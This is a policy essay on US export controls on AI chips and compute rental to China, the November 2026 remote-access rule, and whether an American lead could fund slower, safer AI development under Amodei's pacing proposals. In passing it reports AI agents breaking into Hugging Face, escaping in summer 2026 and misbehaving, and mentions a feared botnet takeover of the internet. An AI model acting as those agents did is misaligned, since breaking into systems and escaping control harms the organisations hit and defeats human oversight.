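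A ban on renting compute would have other drawbacks. Tan notes that the United States can cut off access only once, and that doing so uses up the threat. China could respond by withholding rare earths, as it did in 2025. It also controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, which American weapons makers depend on. Data centres in Southeast Asia might buy Chinese chips to avoid American rules, although Chinese companies had few to export. A ban could also encourage Chinese chipmaking. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) raises the same objection to bans on chip sales.

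A ban on renting compute to China would delay it by one and a half to two and a half months if the ban worked completely. Allowing rentals lets the United States collect information about how the compute is used, but it mostly doesn't. For safety, the delay is worth more than the information unless the government requires cloud companies to report large training runs and has people ready to act on the reports. If it did both, renting might well be safer, because a few months is too short to prepare many defences, especially biological ones.

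### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to settle whether BIS can regulate renting compute. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. A revised version passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Wise (2026) explains that the bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could require licences for remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. The bill would not itself ban anything. Republican and Democratic senators introduced a companion bill, but the act still needs approval from the Senate and the president.

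The two versions cover different services. According to IAPS, the Senate version covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, so a Chinese developer could avoid it by training a model on a service that manages the hardware for its customers. IAPS wants the Senate to include those services.

The House version appears to go further by covering finished software that people use over the internet, which could let BIS control access to American AI models as well as chips. The Commerce Secretary has already sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access, but IAPS finds it unclear whether the letter covered people who used the models online without receiving the weights. A law that gave BIS this authority could serve the safety argument more directly than chip controls do, because BIS could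 restrict a particular model after tests showed it was dangerous, although the restriction would apply only to foreign users.

### What the November 2026 rule restricts

BIS acted before Congress did, with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule controls the chips instead of the rental service. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts renting to such companies after it gets the chips can also need a licence.

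Compute counts as significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. A B200's TPP is about 36,000, so the threshold equals about 330 B200s.

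| Rented compute | TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H200s | 127,000 | 1 percent |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells, if they are B200s | 83 million | 7 times |
| Enough H100s for a 10²⁶-operation run in 60 days | 760 million | 63 times |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 times |

The threshold is much stricter than the one Heim and Egan proposed in 2023. A customer who stayed just below it would need about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But 760 H200s are enough to train many specialised models, including some that could be useful for biology.

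The limit applies to the total across data centres that share work over a network, so a cloud company can't avoid it by dividing one system between several buildings. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centres, which would suit running a large model for millions of users much better than training one. The rule therefore restricts training more than use, which fits its stated purpose. BIS wants to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to "train advanced SI models", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.

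Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports. Tencent's Japanese supplier would presumably need one. Morrison Foerster also mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see.

Because of the risk of diversion, the rule requires licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Southeast Asia, and companies that the US government can supervise will probably own more of the region's chips as a result.

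### What the rule leaves open

The rule depends on what exporters know. BIS expects them to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, but shell companies can defeat these checks as they defeat checks on chip sales.

The rule also seems to let Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States. According to Tan, selling a chip to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent company is foreign. BIS therefore has little power over the customers of a data centre in Virginia, and would need the Remote Access Security Act to gain that power. Tan expects that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones.

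This gap somewhat reduces the United States' lead, but it could help with safety. Chinese developers who moved to data centres in Virginia would be renting where American agencies have the most legal authority to observe them, though they may stay away for that reason. The government still needs to require cloud companies to check their customers and report large training runs.

The official reasons for the rule are competition and denying technology to adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also says, unusually for an agency announcing its own regulation, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs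 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

Johnson suggests that the restrictions also reflect growing concern about AI's use in hacking and designing biological weapons. That may be true of some officials, but the rule applies based on where a customer is headquartered, so a French or American company could rent the same chips for the same work. The rule also repealed the diffusion framework's control on the weights of advanced models, which addressed the spread of dangerous models more directly.

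Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal may explain the timing, but work on the rule probably began earlier, since lawyers at Wiley called it "long-awaited" and its 132 pages would be hard to write in a few days.

No CNAS author appears to have published a response to the rule by early December. CNAS's commentary in the preceding weeks included an article by Emily Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri that called the Nvidia scandal a wake-up call for Congress. The rule goes against Egan and Heim's 2025 proposal in one respect, because it also restricts American cloud companies that rent to China from data centres abroad. But BIS could put much of their proposal into practice by licensing only rentals by companies that verify their customers, report large training runs and agree to shut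 off access on request.

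## Whether a lead over China would be used to go more slowly

Controls on selling or renting chips to China could make American laboratories safer without restricting them. A company that is nine months ahead of its nearest foreign rival can spend three months testing a model and still release it first. If the controls widen the American lead, they give American companies time to be careful. Someone who worries about dangerous AI then has a reason to support the same policies as someone who wants to beat China.

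### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises:

1. The controls give the United States a longer lead.
2. American companies and officials know roughly how long the lead is.
3. They choose to spend part of it on caution.
4. Competition among American companies doesn't force each of them to go at full speed anyway.

The first premise is fairly secure, since the controls have probably added some months to the lead despite the smuggling. The second is less certain. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks put the lead at only six to nine months. DeepSeek's R1 had been little more than four months behind OpenAI's o1, and companies in either country may have better models that they haven't released. If officials plan around nine months and really have four, they could use up the whole lead without noticing.

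The other two premises concern what Americans do with a lead, which chip controls don't determine.

### Whether CNAS authors make this argument

No CNAS author appears to have stated in full the argument that a lead over China would be used to go more slowly. Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025) is the closest in subject. He compares the contest over AI to the nuclear arms race and the space race. According to CNAS's summary (2025), the report looks beyond military and economic advantage to norms of conflict, state power, bioethics and catastrophic risks. Drexel therefore treats catastrophe as part of the rivalry, which is different from claiming that the country in front would slow down.

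*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Janet Egan and her co-authors, describes another use for the lead: giving early warning to people preparing defences. This requires a gap between leaders and followers, but the leaders don't have to wait, and the report criticises the 2023 call for a pause. Paul Scharre's 2024 report is about delaying other developers' access to dangerous capabilities.

The statement of purpose for CNAS's AI security project comes closest to arguing that the United States would use a lead over China to go more slowly. It ties American advantage in computing hardware to governing the most capable AI systems. The argument is consistent with the project's publications but doesn't appear in them.

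### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known version of this argument in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's rise. He said that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

Amodei turned this into a plan in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to slow down the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

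He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the faults researchers now need to study. But he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make their models follow human intentions more reliably.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with about the same access as employees. Second, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.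 CNAS authors have recommended most of these chip measures to preserve America's compute advantage.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlines a law that would slow AI development mainly through a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

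*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply to people who object that China won't wait, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to restrain China, including the Chip Security Act.

Rhodium Group describes the logic more bluntly, saying that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can accept such limits only if China slows down in parallel. On this view, the controls are necessary for caution at home, not just helpful.

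Amodei wrote in September that companies could slow down without sacrificing the American lead. This can't be true of a lead measured in months if China keeps its old speed, because every month of waiting shortens the lead by a month. It could be true if the controls slowed China as much as the waiting period slowed the United States. It could also be partly true if Chinese developers keep up by copying American models, since slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

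### How much caution the lead can pay for

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates how much Amodei's measures would delay AI. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer waiting period, he assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, which he considers generous.

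| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic also put off training its next model by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research continues in the meantime.

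If the lead is six to nine months, the longer waiting period would use up to five months of it and leave between one and five and a half. The lead would be long enough, but only just at the lower end. Using the earlier conversion from compute to time, strict enforcement of the chip controls might add three to six months to the lead by 2030. The controls could therefore add roughly as much time as the waiting period uses, and a decision to sell China many more chips could cancel much of that gain.

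The year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the present lead. Anthropic argued in *2028* that the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping evasion of the controls and the distillation of American models. By the same conversion, a 12-month lead requires a ninefold advantage in compute and a 24-month lead requires an 81-fold one. In Rhodium's most favourable scenario, the advantage is only 17-fold in 2030. Chip controls alone therefore can't produce the upper end of Anthropic's range, and most of the extra time would have to come from preventing copying and theft.

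Lifland thinks even that would be far too short. He expects that making the danger very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. Nobody knows how long the safety research will take, so his estimate is no more certain than Amodei's. But if Lifland is closer to being right, how chip controls affect the chances of an agreement matters more than the few months they add to the lead.

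### Spending compute instead of months

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that months are the wrong measure of America's lead over China. Parrack thinks the US is only a few months ahead in AI research but has nine times China's compute. Companies could cap the compute they use to develop new models and keep running existing ones for customers and the military.

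Parrack estimates that an American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast, because adding chips to research has diminishing returns. These two numbers imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute (3.5^0.51 ≈ 1.9). If that holds generally, the laboratory could move half of its research compute to safety work and still go

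(3.5 / 2)^0.51 ≈ 1.3 times as fast as its rival.

American companies would also have plenty of compute left for other uses. Suppose China has one unit of compute and American companies together have nine. If China spends half a unit on research and the American companies together spend the same amount, they have 8.5 units left for running models, 17 times as much as China.

This is a better case for caution than one based only on a lead measured in months, but it depends on the ninefold figure, which is higher than most of the other estimates. It also assumes that China's compute stays divided. If Beijing pooled three laboratories of the size in the example, the American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, leaving it little compute to spare. Parrack lists this among the main objections, along with the possibility that the United States slows down and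 the export controls then fail. The second risk is real, since perhaps a third of China's compute comes from smuggling.

Parrack adds two reasons why caution may reduce a lead less than it seems. First, OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. Second, a lead is of little use if China can steal the best model's weights, so time spent securing laboratories uses up some of the lead but also protects it.

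### The case against from Sacks and Huang

Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from a lead of six to nine months, which he thinks is so short that it could be lost through overregulation. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

David Sacks's most awkward question for Amodei is why AI companies need the government at all. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports his argument that they could slow down without Washington's permission. Sacks has also criticised a proposed threshold for safety rules of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what a leading model takes to train. He expects it to burden smaller developers and give rich laboratories an edge (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). This is a fair objection to the number, but Congress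 could answer it by choosing a higher one.

According to Rhodium, Jensen Huang regards AI that improves itself as another stage in normal development. If he is right, there is no especially dangerous period for which the United States should save up a lead, and there is one less reason to reject his case for selling chips to China. The escapes of American AI agents in summer 2026 make his view harder to accept.

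### Whether American companies would slow down

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies that can build models at or near the frontier. Each one's nearest rival is another American company, which may be only weeks behind. A company that waits 90 days could therefore lose customers to an American competitor even while the United States keeps its lead over China, and chip controls don't reduce that risk.

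Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the industry as racing outright for market share and investors' money, and objects to letting it regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow down. Amodei partly agrees, writing that commercial incentives can push companies towards carelessness and that a company at the front speeds up the whole field.

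This is also the best answer to Sacks. Companies can slow down alone, but only for as long as competition allows. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone, which suggests roughly how long a company can wait alone. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult, presumably because of antitrust law, and need government support.

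The United States had a lead throughout the first four years of the chip controls, and its companies mostly used it to develop AI as fast as they could. The clearest slowdowns came only after agents had escaped. Amodei would reply that earlier models gave researchers too little to study, so past behavior is not a fair test of what companies would do now. Even so, nothing requires companies to use the extra months for caution. In December 2026 Congress was about to pass three chip bills, while the speed limits existed only as Amodei's outline and one company's experiment. If only the chip bills become law, American companies will probably keep using their lead to develop AI quickly.

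### How China might respond

Controls could also make China less careful. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to gain an overwhelming advantage, they have reason to spend more on AI, hide what they are building and refuse limits that would keep them in second place. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to such an advantage and why Americans assume they would still control AI powerful enough to provide it.

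China may not be racing towards the systems that Amodei fears. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, is less central to leading Chinese developers' thinking, and that Beijing sees AI more as a means to other ends. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to the idea of governing AI through compute, and criticizes the belief that whoever builds general intelligence first wins everything. If these papers are right, a policy based on that belief could help persuade Beijing of it.

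Stan relays hostile Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay, as reported in the Global Times, a state newspaper. The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation in slowing AI while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

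A state newspaper chose these critics, so their views are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. Xiang's objection is still a good one, because it is hard to persuade a country to join a mutual slowdown when it is also the target of that slowdown.

The evidence that controls make China race harder is weak, because China has pursued its own chips both when the United States refused to sell to it and when it agreed to. The worry about concealment is better founded, because companies that hold smuggled chips have a strong reason to keep them off any register. An agreement that depended on declared data centres might therefore have to begin with an amnesty for those companies.

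### What Trump and Xi said about AI in 2026

The diplomatic record is mixed. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American rule on remote access took effect.

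The official Chinese account is in People's Daily Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in areas including farm products, energy and "super intelligence". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish guardrails, which the Chinese account doesn't mention.

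*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi did not settle the dispute over chips. *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and that its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

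Tighter controls did not stop the two governments from talking about AI safety, even in the same week. But a hotline and a statement about human control required little of either side, and neither government has yet had to decide whether to accept a limit on its own best models.

### Chips as leverage and as a means of verification

Defenders of the controls can reply that the restrictions give China a reason to negotiate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing needs to stop the "spiral" of new export controls. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for limits on training. Anthropic makes the related claim that a large lead would help American efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

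But a government can use the controls as leverage only if it is willing to give some of them up. Someone whose priority is keeping China behind won't do that, and Amodei's plan not to relax export controls seems to rule it out too. An offer to lift controls will also matter less to China as it makes more of its own chips, so a government that means to bargain with them should do so early.

China might accept a ceiling on model capabilities more readily than a freeze on each country's compute, because a freeze would preserve its disadvantage while a ceiling would let it catch up to the permitted level. Amodei prefers capability-based rules for American law, while Lifland prefers caps on the compute used for AI research.

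Any such agreement would need verification. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Location checks on chips could help with verification. If 50,000 chips at a declared site kept responding to these checks from there, neither government could have moved them to a secret site.

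The checks that Congress is considering would cover only a small part of this. They apply to American chips sold abroad, but China's data centres also contain Huawei chips, older Nvidia chips and smuggled ones. Tighter controls would reduce the share of Chinese compute that American tracking could cover. China would also want to check data centres in Virginia and Texas, where the Chip Security Act imposes no requirements.

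Lifland would therefore order the steps differently from Amodei. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard for an agreement. He would have American companies resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing, while the government worked to slow China down. A pause would be a more convincing signal than an offer to talk from a country that is still accelerating, but it would use up part of a short lead before China had agreed to anything.
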